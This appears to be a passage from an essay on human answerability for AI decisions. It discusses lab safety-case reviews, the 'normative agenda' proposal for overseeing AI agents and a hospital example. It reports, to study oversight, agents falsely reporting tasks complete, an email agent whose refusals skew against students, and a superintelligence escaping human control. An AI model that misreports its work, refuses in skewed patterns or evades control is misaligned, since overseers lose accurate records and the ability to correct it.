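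OpenAI had introduced safety cases by November, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. Its Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them. Other companies have comparable bodies. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* quotes a Google DeepMind policy that gives the task to "appropriate corporate governance bodies" and lists several councils.

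Committees are a sensible way to find mistakes, but they make the test of unity harder to pass. One member may understand the containment, another the training, and only the chair may expect to answer for the decision. That would repeat the problem of the programmers and the commanders. The committee could avoid it by choosing one member to read the whole case, question the specialists, and sign it, giving her reasons.

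It also matters when she first sees the case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises safety cases for AI alignment because researchers have presented them as justifications written after development. In industries such as aviation, a safety case is meant to help engineers reduce hazards throughout a system's life. Someone who receives a finished system and safety case can do little except accept or refuse. If she had followed the case from the start, she could have asked for a missing group of patients to be tested while there was still time. OpenAI's reviews before each stage allow some of this earlier involvement.

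There may be AI systems that nobody could responsibly answer for. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, think even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if its abilities far exceeded what people can understand. They propose agreed limits on capability, which a company could pass only after showing its safeguards were adequate. The first limit would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. They leave open how anyone would enforce these limits.

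### Oversight before the system acts

A safety case describes what a system will probably do, but not necessarily what the person in charge wants from it. Kiener, who argued that people could voluntarily take on answerability, has since worked with others on a way to state those wishes in advance. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that take so many small actions that nobody could approve each one without losing the benefit of having an agent.

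Their example is an agent that handles a research leader's correspondence. It declines meetings when her diary is full or the request seems unimportant, and every refusal looks reasonable. But students tend to ask at short notice, so after a week most of the refusals have gone to students who need supervision. She would reject that pattern if she saw it, but she couldn't see it from any single refusal.

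Baum and colleagues would have her write a "normative agenda" before the agent starts. In it she states what the agent is for, what it may and may not do, which considerations it should weigh, and when it must hand a decision back to her. She later inspects what the agent did, notices what she forgot to mention (perhaps that students come first), and revises the agenda. They intend this process to supplement intervention while the agent is working, since the agenda also specifies when a person should step in.

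The research leader can endorse every line of her agenda because she wrote it. But the agent must also apply it to cases she did not think of, and how it does so depends on its training, so her inspections are essential. In the transplant unit, a slightly low dose would look unremarkable in one patient's notes, but a review of six months of doses and blood levels might show that the low doses were concentrated in one group of patients.

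Under this scheme, she must answer for harm within the scope of her role even if she was not at fault. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people cannot be answerable for a harm if they had no opportunity in the situation to respond to the reasons against what they did. Baum and colleagues reply that she had an earlier opportunity, when she could have taken precautions against that type of harm. This reply suits outputs that no human judged, because it requires only that guarding against such harms was part of her job, not that she considered the particular output.

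If she wrote a reasonable agenda and the agent failed to follow it because of how it was built, its provider is answerable too. Baum and colleagues insist that responsibility is not a fixed amount to be divided, so the provider's responsibility does not reduce hers. A family could demand a full explanation from both. She deserves blame only if she was careless and has no excuse, for example if she skipped the inspections.

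Following the philosophers Hindriks and Veluwenkamp, Baum and colleagues also say that the task is better described as building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable than as finding someone to blame for harm. This approach is attractive for a hospital because people can assess the level of risk before any patient is hurt, and without judging individual outputs, whereas they can assign blame only after the harm has happened.

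But someone has to decide what risk is acceptable and for whom. Even if a hospital accepted two lost organs in a thousand patients in exchange for fewer toxic effects, both patients might come from a group of twenty. The risk in that group would be one in ten, and the hospital might well refuse to use the rule on them. Whoever chooses to look at the whole thousand instead of the twenty has to defend that choice to the families. Setting an acceptable risk therefore changes what she must answer for, but someone must still answer.

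The aim also assumes that the hospital can estimate the risk, which it cannot do for patients unlike those in its tests. Given such uncertainty, Baum and colleagues would postpone using high-risk agents until developers can build ones that follow an agenda and leave records people can inspect. They cite tests in which agents reported that a task was complete when it was not, so a hospital that relied on such reports would be inspecting false records.

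They acknowledge that an agenda and a schedule of inspections can produce documents that satisfy a regulator without changing what the system does. Their account covers only a single person who supervises one or more agents, not an institution. The hospital would therefore have to assign the job to a particular person, such as the medical director, and give that person the time to do it and the power to change the agenda.

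She might begin by requiring the system to refer to a doctor any patient unlike those in the labelled cases. If the system failed to recognise such a patient, its provider would have to explain why, but she would have to explain the missed referral if she had never included the requirement.
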